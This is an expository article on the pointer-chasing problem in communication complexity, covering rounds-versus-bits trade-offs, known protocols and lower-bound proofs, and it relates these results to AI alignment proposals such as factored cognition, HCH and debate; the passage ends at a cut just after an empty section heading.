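# Pointer Chasing and the Depth of Task Decomposition

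## The pointer-chasing problem and the schemes it is used to model

Pointer chasing is a problem in communication complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that measures how much parties must tell each other to compute something when each holds only part of the input. Two parties each hold a table of pointers. They start at a fixed entry of one table, follow its pointer into the other table, follow the next one back, and report where they end up after k steps. They need very little communication if they can take k turns, but can need vastly more with one turn fewer. This jump is the main reason people study the problem.

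Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced the pointer-chasing problem in 1984 and worked out the two-step case. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, list later applications to Boolean circuits, streaming algorithms, distributed computing, differential privacy and the limits of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

The problem also looks relevant to proposals for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems by splitting a hard question among many workers, human or machine, who each see a small piece and pass on a short message. If answering the question requires a long chain of lookups, a theorem about how many turns two parties need should be relevant to the scheme's design, though which feature of the scheme it applies to is less obvious than it seems.

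### Two parties, bits and rounds

Andrew Yao introduced the two-party model in 1979. The parties, conventionally called Alice and Bob, each have an input that the other cannot see, and both know which function of the two inputs they want to compute. They agree on a protocol beforehand and then take turns sending messages. The model measures only communication, so each party can do unlimited computation.

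Communication complexity measures a protocol by the total number of bits sent and the number of rounds. A round is one turn of communication, after which the receiver can act on the message. Sending a thousand bits at once takes one round, while sending ten single bits back and forth takes ten.

Mao and colleagues represent a deterministic protocol as a binary tree. Each branching point belongs to Alice or Bob, and its owner's input determines which branch to follow. Each leaf holds an answer. The length of the longest path from the root to a leaf is the number of bits exchanged in the worst case. The number of rounds is one more than the most times ownership changes along any path.

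Randomised protocols add coin flips. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025), in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, use the public-coin version, in which Alice and Bob share a random string of any length. Such a protocol has error ε if, on every input, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε. A zero-error protocol never gives a wrong answer, and the coins affect only how many bits Alice and Bob exchange. Researchers often prove lower bounds by drawing the inputs at random and asking how well a deterministic protocol can do on most of them. Fischer and colleagues point out that these bounds are the strongest, because they imply bounds for both deterministic and randomised protocols.

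### Following a chain of k pointers

Alice's input is a table A with n entries and Bob's is a table B with n entries. Each entry is a number from 1 to n. The chain starts at p(0) = 1 and continues by the rule

- p(r) = A(p(r − 1)) when r is odd,
- p(r) = B(p(r − 1)) when r is even.

The task is to find p(k), or just one bit of it. Mao and colleagues ask for its parity, and Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, asks for its first bit. If the one-bit version still requires a lot of communication, the length of the answer cannot be the reason.

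Take n = 8 and k = 4, with these tables:

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's table A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Bob's table B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Alice looks up entry 1 and sends 3. Bob looks up entry 3 and sends 6. Alice looks up entry 6 and sends 2, and Bob looks up entry 2 and sends 5. Naming one of eight entries takes three bits, so the four messages take twelve bits in total. In general, when Alice speaks first, k rounds and about k log n bits suffice (logarithms are to base 2).

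Alice could instead send her whole table, which takes 24 bits. Bob would then trace the chain privately and announce 5, using two rounds and 27 bits in total. The difference hardly matters at this size. With 2²⁰ entries per table, about a million, the step-by-step protocol takes 80 bits for four steps, while sending Alice's table takes about 21 million.

Saving rounds is hard because Bob can't tell that his entry 3 matters until Alice tells him that her entry 1 holds a 3. Before her message arrives, he has no reason to prefer any of his eight entries. If he speaks first, no message he can send is both short and useful, so a k-round protocol in which Bob starts does about as well as a protocol with k − 1 rounds in which Alice starts.

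Papers count rounds and steps differently, and their counts are often off by one from each other. In the example, Bob knows the chain ends at 5 once Alice sends 2. His final message still counts because Mao and colleagues require the messages alone to determine the answer. If only Bob had to know it, three rounds would be enough. Viola numbers the steps from zero and lets the wrong player start, so his k-step chain follows k + 1 pointers. In *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011), the "r-round" problem applies each table r times, for a total of 2r steps.

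In a layered version of the problem, each step has its own set of links. Radhakrishnan and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *Pointer Chasing*, draw k + 1 layers of points, with one arrow from each point to some point in the next layer. Alice and Bob know alternate sets of arrows. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses a version with k players, one for each set. A layered chain never revisits a point, whereas a long chain through only two tables can loop.

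### Factored cognition, HCH and debate

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each of which a worker can handle while knowing little about the rest. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. You may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get fifteen minutes of their own time but run so fast that you see their answers at once. Each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the worker at the top receives "What is 351 * 5019?" and can pass down smaller products such as 300 * 5019. The same page describes a simpler arrangement, in which workers act in a line and each continues from the previous worker's notes. This makes the sequence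 of steps plain, whereas it can be hidden in a tree of delegated tasks.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the limiting case of the tree. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), describes a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. This helps only if Hugh breaks questions down. As a commenter on the post observed, if he passes each question on unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies, none of whom works on the question. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called HCH a model of what a good answer is, namely what a human would say with more thought and more resources. Nobody can run HCH itself, but researchers use it as a guide for methods that can be run. In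 *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed one such method, iterated amplification, which trains a system on answers that its overseers assemble from solutions to easier subproblems.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which both systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one wins exactly when the other loses. The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question for any given setting. In the paper's example of choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's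 passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The full argument is a tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it, so the judge never sees a full list of reasons for and against each place.

### From tables to workers

When pointer chasing is used to model task decomposition, the tables represent the input, split so that no worker has all of it, and Alice and Bob represent two workers or two groups of workers. The limit on the bits they may exchange corresponds to a message cap b, the most bits one worker may send in one round. The number of rounds corresponds to sequential depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another however many workers run in parallel.

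No published work appears to apply the pointer-chasing bounds to factored cognition or debate directly, so this correspondence is an inference, but there is closely related work. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) divides a long input equally among language-model agents and lets them send each other one token at a time. One of its tasks is to find the friend of the boss of b when each agent holds a single fact. A managing agent has to ask who the boss is and wait for the name before it can ask for that person's friend, which makes the task two-step pointer chasing. The paper measures depth by the longest path of dependent moves, as a stand-in for elapsed time.

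There is also a precedent for treating many workers as two parties. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) uses the two-party bound to prove limits on state-space models, a family of neural networks that read a sequence step by step. In the proof, Alice represents about half of K players and Bob represents the rest. If each player may send c bits in a round, each side can send about Kc/2. Likewise, with w workers and a message cap of b bits, each side can send at most about wb/2 bits per round. Communication within a side doesn't count for Alice and Bob, so the grouping can only make the task easier, and a lower bound for the two of them also holds for the workers.

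Pointer chasing matches these schemes least well in its assumption that each party's input is private. Alice can never look into Bob's table, but Ought lets workers pass around pointers to data, which the next worker may open or pass on unopened. The purpose is to let someone with fifteen minutes work on a book or a list of a million items. If any worker can open any entry, the input is no longer split between two parties and the bounds do not apply as they stand.

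*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-table version of pointer chasing to measure the work done by the software that manages a language model's context and memory. Following k pointers takes k reads if the agent can jump to any address. If it must move a reading head along a tape, and looks only at entries that the chain has already pointed to, the head travels a distance on the order of kn on average. This result concerns a single agent's access to memory and places no limit on rounds between workers.

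### Three things that "depth" can mean

The example has a sequential depth of four if each round carries one pointer, because nobody can look up an entry before learning which entry to look up.

Recursion depth is the number of levels in a tree of questions and subquestions. For example, the question of where four steps lead from entry 1 can be split into where two steps lead from 1 and where two more lead from there. Each half splits again into single lookups, so four steps take three levels of questions, and 1,024 steps take eleven. Yet the second half of the chain cannot begin until the first half has returned its answer (6, in the example), so the lookups still happen one at a time. The longest run of dependent work can therefore be far larger than the number of levels. A commenter on the HCH post asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day and ten questions for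 the level below, and Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity. The longest run of dependent work in that tree is about ten days if everyone can ask all ten questions at once, but over a billion days if each question has to wait for the answer to the one before. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) identifies recursion depth as the key resource for language models that call themselves on subtasks, with no advantage over a single context when the number of levels is constant and exponentially more computational power when it is unbounded.

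The remaining meaning is how much a judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of yes-or-no questions a human answers in a protocol. These numbers can be very small in cross-examination, a form of debate in which one debater writes out the whole chain and the other names a step as wrong. Suppose the first debater claims the chain runs 3, 6, 7, 4. The opponent names the third step, and the judge opens entry 6 of Alice's table and finds a 2 where the debater wrote 7. One table lookup settles the dispute however long the chain is, although naming the step takes about log k bits and the judge must be able to trust the entry.

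A single chain can therefore take k sequential steps, form a tree of questions about log k levels deep, and still require very little work from the person who checks it. Views differ on which of these quantities, if any, the pointer-chasing bounds constrain. One view is that they constrain sequential depth, so a scheme whose workers hold separate pieces and send short messages needs as many rounds as the chain has steps. Another is that logarithmic depth is enough, because the workers can use pointer doubling. In this technique, many workers find where two steps lead from every entry at once, then four, then eight, which reaches k steps in about log k rounds but requires much more communication. Proponents of debate can instead argue that the judge need not follow the chain at all, provided that a capable opponent can find the incorrect step.

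## How much communication one fewer round costs

For two tables of n = 2²⁰ entries and a chain of k = 32 steps, announcing one pointer per message takes 32 rounds and k log n = 640 bits. With 31 rounds, the simplest protocol that never errs sends about a million bits and finds only one bit of the answer. How much of this increase is unavoidable depends on whether the protocol may use randomness, how long the chain is, and constants that the theorems as usually stated leave out.

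### Two protocols that save one round

If the parties only want to know whether the last pointer is odd or even, they can save a round by sending parities in advance. In Mao and colleagues' version, each party first sends the parity of every entry in their table, and the two then follow the chain as usual but stop one step early. Only the list from the owner of the last table is needed. In the eight-entry example, where the chain runs 3, 6, 2, 5, Alice sends 3. Bob replies with 6 and eight bits for the parities of his entries. Alice looks up her entry 6, finds a 2, sees from Bob's list that his entry 2 is odd, and announces "odd". This takes three rounds and 15 bits, while the four-round protocol for the same one-bit answer takes 10 bits. The list has one bit per entry, so with 2²⁰ entries the total is about 1.05 million bits.

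Nisan and Wigderson's *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (1993) gives a randomised protocol that finds the whole pointer. Alice and Bob use shared coins to pick 10n/k entry numbers at random, and each sends the contents of those entries in their own table in their first message. They then follow the chain. If a lookup leads to a sampled entry in the other party's table, the party who made the lookup can do the other's next step too. Suppose the sample includes entry 6 in the example. Bob looks up entry 3 and gets 6. He already knows that Alice's entry 6 holds a 2, so he looks up his own entry 2 and announces 5 in the second round.

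The protocol fails only if the chain misses the sample every time, in which case the parties give up. Alice can't use Bob's sample in her first message, and the last pointer needs no further lookup, which leaves k − 2 useful chances to hit the sample. Each succeeds with probability 10/k, so the chance of missing them all is about (1 − 10/k)^(k − 2). This is roughly 1 in 76,000 for k = 32 and approaches e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, for long chains. The chance of failure is this small for any choice of tables, because the coins don't depend on the tables. If the chain loops back to an earlier entry, both parties remember what that entry held, which also saves a round.

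Theorists usually state the amount of communication only up to a constant factor, so "order n" could mean n/100 bits or 50n bits. Sending parities takes order n bits, and random sharing takes order (n/k + k) log n, which looks smaller once k is larger than log n. With n = 2²⁰ and k = 32, log n is 20, so random sharing should need slightly fewer bits.

Random sharing takes far more communication than the parity list. Its sample contains 327,680 entries from each table at 20 bits each, or 13.1 million bits in total, which is more than twelve times the length of the parity list. Sending Alice's entire table would take only 21 million. The difference comes from the factor of 10 in the sample size and the factor of 2 for two tables, and with these constants random sharing uses fewer bits than the parity list only for chains of more than about 400 steps. If the parties accept giving up a third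 of the time, they can share just 3.6% of each table, or about 1.5 million bits in total, but that is still more than the parity list needs for an answer that is never wrong. The main advantage of random sharing for a short chain is that it finds the whole pointer.

### What the lower bounds guarantee

Papadimitriou and Sipser conjectured that for any fixed k, a protocol with k − 1 rounds must send on the order of n bits, and they proved it for k = 2. *Pointer chasing via triangular discrimination* (Yehudayoff, 2016) surveys the work that followed. Duris, Galil and Schnitger proved the conjecture for deterministic protocols in 1984. Nisan and Wigderson improved the dependence on k and added a bound for randomised protocols. In 2000 Klauck observed that Nisan and Wigderson's deterministic proof also implies a nearly sharp randomised bound, but this argument shows that some distribution of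 tables is hard without identifying it. Yehudayoff proved a bound for uniformly random tables, and Mao and colleagues then removed a subtracted term from it.

| Authors | Year | Bits needed, up to a constant | Protocols covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Sipser | 1984 | n | deterministic | k = 2, one round |
| Duris, Galil and Schnitger | 1984 | n/k² | deterministic | k − 1 rounds |
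| Nisan and Wigderson | 1993 | n − k log n | deterministic | k rounds, Bob first |
| Nisan and Wigderson | 1993 | n/k² − k log n | randomised | k rounds, Bob first |
| Klauck | 2000 | n/k + k | randomised | exactly k rounds, Bob first |
| Ponzio, Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh | 2001 | n log⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ n | sources differ | fixed k, k rounds, Bob first, whole pointer |
| Yehudayoff | 2016 | n/k − k log n | randomised | k rounds, Bob first, random tables |
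| Mao and colleagues | 2024 | n/k + k | randomised | exactly k − 1 rounds, random tables |
| Fischer and colleagues | 2025 | k log(n/k) | randomised | any number of rounds |

As in the previous section, k rounds with Bob speaking first are about as useful as k − 1 rounds with Alice speaking first.

The bound by Ponzio, Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh uses the iterated logarithm log⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ n, which is the logarithm taken k − 1 times in a row. Fischer and colleagues list this bound as deterministic, while Yehudayoff describes it as randomised, as does Zhang (2026) in *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity*. The bound matches a deterministic protocol by Damm, Jukna and Sgall, so for a fixed number of steps the communication needed to find the whole pointer is known up to a constant. The iterated logarithm shrinks very fast as k grows. For n = 2²⁰, its successive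 values are 20, 4.3, 2.1 and 1.1, so for a chain of five steps the bound is already close to n.

Randomisation reduces the communication needed for longer chains. A deterministic protocol that uses one fewer round must send on the order of n bits as long as k log n is well below n, and the parity protocol matches this bound. The randomised lower bound is n/k, and random sharing comes within a factor of about log n of it. Nisan and Wigderson concluded that randomisation is more powerful than determinism when the number of rounds is limited.

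For n = 2²⁰ and k = 32, n/k is 32,768, about fifty times the 640 bits that suffice with all 32 rounds. However, the lower bound for one fewer round is n/k multiplied by a small constant. Mao and colleagues prove that a protocol that is right on at least two thirds of random tables must send more than 0.0039·n/(k − 1) bits, which is 132 bits here. Yehudayoff's explicit bound, n/(1000k) − k log n, is negative. Neither bound shows that losing a round requires more than 640 bits at this size.

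So neither theorem proves that the 31-round version of this problem costs more than the 32-round version. The protocols above need a million bits or more, so the low figure probably reflects slack in the proofs. For larger tables, the bound from Mao and colleagues does prove a gap. With the chain still at 32 steps, it exceeds k log n at around six million entries. At 2³³ entries, or 8.6 billion, it requires more than a million bits, while the step-by-step protocol needs 1,056. Whether the bound proves a gap for a particular table size and chain length depends on its constants.

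### Why rounds stop mattering for long chains

The lower bound of n/k falls as the chain gets longer, while the communication needed to follow the chain rises. The two meet near k = √n, which is 1,024 steps for tables of 2²⁰ entries. Beyond that point, the question is whether a protocol could use less communication than following every step.

Fischer and colleagues dropped the limit on rounds and proved that a randomised protocol with a small constant error rate must send at least order k log(n/k) bits, however many rounds it uses. For k = 32 and n = 2²⁰, this expression equals 480, compared with 640 for the obvious protocol, so apart from the constant factor, extra rounds can reduce communication by almost nothing. For protocols that never err, they also proved a lower bound of order k log log k, which is stronger only when k is close to n.

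To save a round, the parties must send information about entries they will probably never visit, but on a long chain this adds little to the communication needed to follow the chain. For k = 2¹⁵, or 32,768 steps, following the chain takes 655,360 bits. The random sample contains only 320 entries from each table, so saving a round adds 12,800 bits, or about 2%. At k = 1,024, the sample must be larger, and it takes twenty times as many bits as following the chain. The two amounts are equal at about 4,600 steps, so in practice the threshold is a few times higher than √n.

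Earlier work also ran into a barrier at √n because it used random tables. When every entry points to a uniformly random place, the chain is likely to revisit an entry after about √n steps and then repeat the same cycle. The parties can reuse what they have already said, so a longer chain requires no more communication. With random tables of 2²⁰ entries, for example, a chain of 100,000 steps typically needs no more communication than its first few thousand. Fischer and colleagues got past this barrier by designing tables in which the chain keeps reaching new entries.

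#### "Exactly" and "at most" k − 1 rounds

The "+ k" in two of the bounds above has a rather trivial source. Every round carries at least one bit, so a protocol with exactly k − 1 rounds sends at least k − 1 bits, whatever it computes. This argument does not apply to a protocol that finishes early. Fischer and colleagues point out that the results by Klauck and by Mao and colleagues therefore cover protocols with *at most* k − 1 rounds only if the "+ k" is dropped, which leaves only n/k.

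For the short chain in the running example, this changes a bound of order 32,768 by only 32, which hardly matters. For the chain of 32,768 steps, n/k is only 32, and nearly all of the original bound came from counting rounds. System designers care about the "at most" version because a worker who finishes early should not count as a violation. Fischer and colleagues prove a bound for this version by combining the surviving n/k with their own result. They show that a randomised protocol with at most k − 1 rounds must send order n/k + k log(n/k) bits, which nearly matches Nisan and Wigderson's random sharing for all chain lengths.

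It also settles part of a conjecture by Mao and colleagues, who had suggested that a better protocol might remove the factor log n from the cost of random sharing. Fischer and colleagues showed that no protocol can do so when k grows like a fixed power of n between √n and n. The question remains open for shorter chains, except very short ones, where the parity list already does better.

### Saving many rounds

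A scheme designer is more likely to want to cut 32 rounds to 5 than to 31. Either reduction needs at most about n log n bits of communication, or 21 million in the example, because Alice can always send her whole table and finish in two rounds.

Sharing random entries lets the parties approach that ceiling gradually. Suppose Alice sends a random fraction g of her table and Bob sends none of his. Bob can then do about a fraction g of Alice's lookups for her. Each one saves two rounds, because her turn disappears and his two neighbouring turns merge into one. Alice makes half of the k lookups, so on average the parties save gk rounds for g·n log n bits. In the example, this is 655,360 bits per round saved. Sending half of her table takes 10.5 million bits and reduces the number of rounds from 32 to about 16. The number of rounds varies by chance, so to be almost certain of saving even one,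 the parties must send enough bits to save many more on average. The original protocol, which samples 10n/k entries from both tables, finishes in about 17 rounds on average at this size.

If the answer is a single bit, the parties can also work from both ends of the chain. Bob sends the parity of each of his entries. Alice uses his list to work out the parity two steps ahead for each of her entries, and sends those parities back. Each further list gives parities one step further ahead, and the same messages also include the next pointer in the chain, followed from its start. The two processes meet after about k/2 rounds. Each list is n bits long, so for any fixed k the total is still of order n.

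The communication required jumps below about k/2 rounds. In *Optimal Two-Round Communication Lower Bound for Graph Connectivity via Pointer Chasing*, Radhakrishnan, Reddy and Venkat extend an earlier deterministic result by Ponzio and his co-authors to randomised protocols. For fixed k and at most k/2 − 1 rounds, even the one-bit problem requires order n log⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ n bits, which grows faster than n.

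The same paper gives a protocol that advances three steps per round. Bob starts by sending the last few bits of every entry in his table. With 2²⁰ entries, five bits narrow each entry down to 32,768 possible values. When Alice finds the first pointer, she has 32,768 candidates for the second, and she sends her own table's entry for each. Bob looks up the true second pointer, finds the third in Alice's list, and looks up the fourth in his own table. Alice has also sent the last few bits of all her entries, so Bob can prepare a list for her in the same way. The protocol needs about k/3 rounds to find the whole pointer, or about k/4 to find one bit of it. For a fixed number of steps, it uses on the order of n log log n bits.

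The known protocols compare as follows for n = 2²⁰ and k = 32:

| Protocol | Rounds | Bits | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pointer per message | 32 | 640 | whole pointer |
| Parity list | 31 | 1.05 million | one bit |
| Sharing half of Alice's table | about 16 on average | 10.5 million | whole pointer |
| Parity lists from the far end | 17 | 15.7 million | one bit |
| Three steps per round | 13 | 17.7 million | whole pointer |
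| Alice's whole table | 2 | 21 million | whole pointer |

Cutting one round multiplies the communication by more than 1,600, and cutting 29 more multiplies it by only another factor of 20. With these protocols, a scheme that can't use one round per step might as well plan for very few rounds, provided that its workers can send messages that large.

It is harder to say whether better protocols could improve this trade-off. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that only a few earlier papers treat fewer than k − 1 rounds. Their own lower bounds are strong but cover only very short chains. They prove that if Bob speaks first, there are three rounds, and both parties must know the answer, then finding the whole pointer takes order n log n bits for k = 5, as does finding one bit of it for k = 7. In both cases, no protocol beats sending the whole table by more than a constant factor. A fourth round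 makes the three-steps-per-round protocol and its one-bit variant possible, and these need only order n log log n bits.

For chains of general length, there are large gaps between the known lower and upper bounds on communication. The lower bound of n/k for saving one round also applies to protocols that save more, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds saved. The communication that random sharing needs does grow, because removing most of the rounds means sending most of a table.

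Zhang identifies an obstacle to closing this gap. In the version of the problem where each step has its own table and no two entries of a table point to the same place, the number of steps a protocol can skip grows with the square of the number of rounds. Zhang writes that it's unclear how current techniques could give substantially stronger bounds when rounds are far fewer than steps. Zhang gets around this by changing the problem so that the parties must carry 2n bits through r layers of pointers at once and combine them at the end. In this version, r rounds require order n log n bits of communication as long as r is much smaller than n.

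A simpler model, which counts the entries an algorithm reads and ignores message length, has no such gap. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) determines the total number of reads for every number of rounds, with a computer-verified proof. At every depth, the best way to give up a round is to merge the last two. Nobody has an equally complete answer for two parties who can compress what they know into any message.

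## How the lower bounds are proved

The lower bounds rely on the fact that a party who speaks too early doesn't know which of their entries will matter. If Bob sends two of his eight entries before hearing from Alice, and her table is random, the chain misses both of them three times out of four. A proof must also show that no cleverer message does much better, and that a bad start in one round leaves the parties just as badly placed in the next.

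### One message about an unknown entry

Radhakrishnan and Mukhopadhyay treat the one-message case as the index problem. Alice holds n random bits, and Bob wants the bit at a position that only he knows. She sends one message, and he guesses the bit. A message of c bits carries at most c bits of information about her string. Because her bits are independent, the information about the individual bits adds up to at most c, so the message carries an average of c/n bits of information about the one Bob wants. With n = 2²⁰ and a 640-bit message, that is about 0.0006 bits.

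This can still improve Bob's guess more than one might expect. To be right with probability 1/2 + δ, he needs a message of at least about 2.9δ²n bits, so 640 bits might allow a success rate of up to 51.5%. If Alice sends 640 of her own bits, his rate is only 50.03%. Radhakrishnan and Mukhopadhyay describe a better method. Alice and Bob share a long list of random strings, Alice names the first one that agrees with hers in at least a fraction 1/2 + δ of positions, and Bob takes his answer from that string. Naming it takes on the order of δ²n bits, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor. A message can therefore give a little information about every entry at once, and a proof for longer chains has to limit how much these small advantages build up from round to round.

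### Removing one round at a time

Round elimination is the usual way to extend the argument to many rounds. The proof starts by assuming that a protocol with too few bits exists. Fixing a first message, keeping only the tables consistent with it, and following the chain one step leaves a protocol with one fewer round for a chain with one fewer pointer. After enough repetitions, no messages remain, and a party has to report on a pointer that is still almost completely uncertain.

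Viola gives a short proof of this kind for deterministic protocols. Its main idea comes from the fixed-set lemma, which *Indistinguishability by adaptive procedures with advice* (Grinberg, Shaltiel and Viola, 2018) proved for a different purpose. The lemma applies to a long list of independent random variables conditioned on an event with probability at least 2⁻ᵃ. One can fix a small set of the variables to particular values so that an algorithm that reads only q variables can hardly distinguish the conditioned list from the original list with the same values fixed. The set's size is at most polynomial in a, q and 1/η, where η is the algorithm's remaining chance of telling the two lists apart.

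Bob sending his most common t-bit message is an event of this sort, with probability at least 2⁻ᵗ. For someone who will read only a few entries, receiving that message is much like learning a small number of entries outright and nothing about the others. Viola uses the fixing procedure from the lemma's proof rather than the lemma itself.

The chain has k pointers and starts at Alice's entry 1. Bob speaks first, the parties have k − 1 rounds, and whoever receives the last message must give the first bit of the last pointer. (Viola swaps the names Alice and Bob.) Suppose a protocol uses s bits in total and gives the correct answer for every pair of tables.

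The proof keeps a set of possible tables for each party. An entry is *fixed* if all tables in the set agree on it. An unfixed entry is *alive* if no single value appears there in as many as 2/n of the tables. For each party, let F be the number of fixed entries. Let H be the number of times one would have to halve the collection of all tables with those fixed entries to reach the size of the current set. Viola's condition, after taking logarithms, is

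F + H ≤ n/4 − 2s,

where s is the number of bits still to be sent. The entry where the chain currently stands must also be alive. At the beginning every table is possible, so F and H are both zero, and the condition holds if s is at most n/8. One round then goes as follows.

1. Bob sends t bits. Keep only the tables for which he sends his most common message. At least a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of his set remains, so his H rises by at most t.
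2. If some unfixed entry of Bob's is no longer alive, one value appears there in at least 2/n of the tables. Keep only those tables and count the entry as fixed. The set shrinks to no less than 2/n of its size, while the collection it is compared with shrinks to 1/n of its size. F therefore rises by one and H falls by at least one. Repeat this until all of Bob's unfixed entries are alive.
3. H can't be negative, so Bob has at most n/4 fixed entries. Alice's entry 1 is alive, so it points to one of them in at most (2/n) × (n/4), or half, of her tables. In the other half it points to an alive entry. There are at most n of these, so at least one of them, i, is the target in 1/(2n) or more of her tables.
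4. Keep only the tables in which Alice's entry 1 points to i. Her F rises by one and her H by at most one.

The chain is now at Bob's entry i, which is alive, and Alice speaks next. The parties have one fewer round and s − t bits left. The right-hand side of the condition has grown by 2t, while Bob's F + H has grown by at most t and Alice's by at most 2. Since t is at least 1, the condition still holds for both. The situation is the same as before with the names exchanged.

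After k − 1 repetitions, no messages remain, and the one remaining pointer is in the other party's table and is alive. Whichever bit the answering party gives, only n/2 values match it, and each appears in fewer than 2/n of the remaining tables, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them. This contradicts the assumption that the protocol never errs. Any protocol that is always right must therefore send more than n/8 bits.

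For n = 2²⁰ this is 131,072 bits, or about 205 times the 640 bits that 32 rounds require. Differences in how papers count rounds change the bound by at most one bit. The randomised theorems in the previous section were too weak to show any gap at this size, but Viola's proof shows one for deterministic protocols. The parity list uses eight times as many bits as the bound, which leaves little room for a better deterministic protocol. The bound is the same for every k. At k = n/8 it holds without any limit on rounds, because a protocol that sends at most n/8 bits cannot have more than n/8 rounds.

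The parity list gives Alice one bit about each of Bob's entries, and one bit is enough to make an entry no longer alive. Once she knows that an entry is odd, for example, n/2 equally likely values remain, each with probability 2/n, which is exactly the threshold.

### The entropy version and its two losses

Viola can follow a single branch of the protocol because one wrong answer is enough for a contradiction. A randomised protocol may give wrong answers on some tables, so the proof of its lower bound must average over all branches. Nisan and Wigderson did this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A random table starts with n log n bits of entropy, and messages of c bits in total can reduce this by at most c bits. Radhakrishnan and Sanyal (2011), in *Disjointness*, use the same kind of information theory to prove the deterministic bound.

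The entropy proofs examine what an observer knows about the next pointer after seeing the history, meaning all the messages so far and all the earlier pointers. Yehudayoff explains why the earlier pointers have to be included. Suppose Bob is about to speak and the chain has reached an entry of Alice's table. Given the history, her table is independent of the chain's current position, because Bob's table determined that position. The value of her current entry is also independent of Bob's new message, because the message depends only on his table and earlier messages. Bob's message therefore gives an observer who knows the history no information about Alice's next pointer. Without the earlier pointers in the history, this independence could fail.

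The earlier pointers are extra information that the protocol did not supply. Mao and colleagues trace the k log n subtracted in the older bounds to including them. The proofs show that the messages and pointers together have high entropy, but k pointers can account for k log n bits of it, so only the remainder must come from the messages.

The other loss occurs when a proof converts entropy into the chance of a correct guess. *Breaking Square-Root Loss Barriers via Min-Entropy* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a biased coin. If heads comes up with probability 1/2 + ε, the coin differs from a fair one by ε in statistical distance, the largest difference between the two coins' probabilities for any event. But its entropy is only about 2.9ε² below one bit. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the shortfall is 0.0003 bits. In general, by Pinsker's inequality, the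 statistical distance between two distributions is at most a constant times the square root of their relative entropy.

In one round, a protocol can achieve the square-root shift, as the index problem shows. On a chain, the proof counts this shift again for every pointer, which weakens the bound. If c bits of communication can shift each guess by an amount of order √(c/n), then k rounds might shift the last one by k√(c/n). This is small only if c is well below n/k², and the randomised bound of Nisan and Wigderson has the same n/k². For 640 bits and 2²⁰ entries, the shift is about 1.5 percentage points per round. Over 32 rounds this adds up to 47 points, which in principle could raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 97%. No known protocol gains nearly that much with so few bits.

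### Triangular discrimination

Yehudayoff removed the repeated square root by measuring the difference between distributions in another way. The triangular discrimination of two distributions p and q is

Δ(p, q) = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. For the biased coin it is about 2ε², so it grows in proportion to the missing entropy. In general it is at most twice the relative entropy, with no square root.

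This helps with a difficulty that arises in every round. The limit on total information bounds how much the messages reveal about a *uniformly random* entry, but the proof needs a bound for the entry the chain has actually reached, and the messages may have made some entries slightly likelier than others. With statistical distance, the correction is √a, where a is small, multiplied by the most that anyone could know about any entry. Yehudayoff's correction ξ instead satisfies an inequality of the form |ξ| ≤ √a × √(b + ξ), where b reflects how much is known about a typical entry. Both factors are small, and some algebra gives ξ ≤ a + 2b, so the bound is on the order of a and b rather than their square roots.

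Each round then adds an amount proportional to the communication itself. Let ℓ be the length of the protocol and δ = 2(ℓ + k log n)/n. Yehudayoff shows that after t rounds, the messages reveal at most 6tδ about the next pointer on average, measured by a one-sided variant of Δ that counts only outcomes the messages have made more likely. The published version of Yehudayoff's paper calls this variant asymmetric triangular discrimination. For a protocol that is right on two thirds of random tables, it must reach roughly (1/9)², or 1/81, by the end. Solving 12k(ℓ + k log n)/n ≥ 1/81 for ℓ gives about n/(972k) − k log n, which Yehudayoff rounds to the bound given in the previous section. The square now appears only once, in the final conversion to a constant error, where it reduces the bound by a factor that doesn't depend on k. The subtracted k log n remains because the proof still treats the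 earlier pointers as known.

### Reducing every protocol to shared entries

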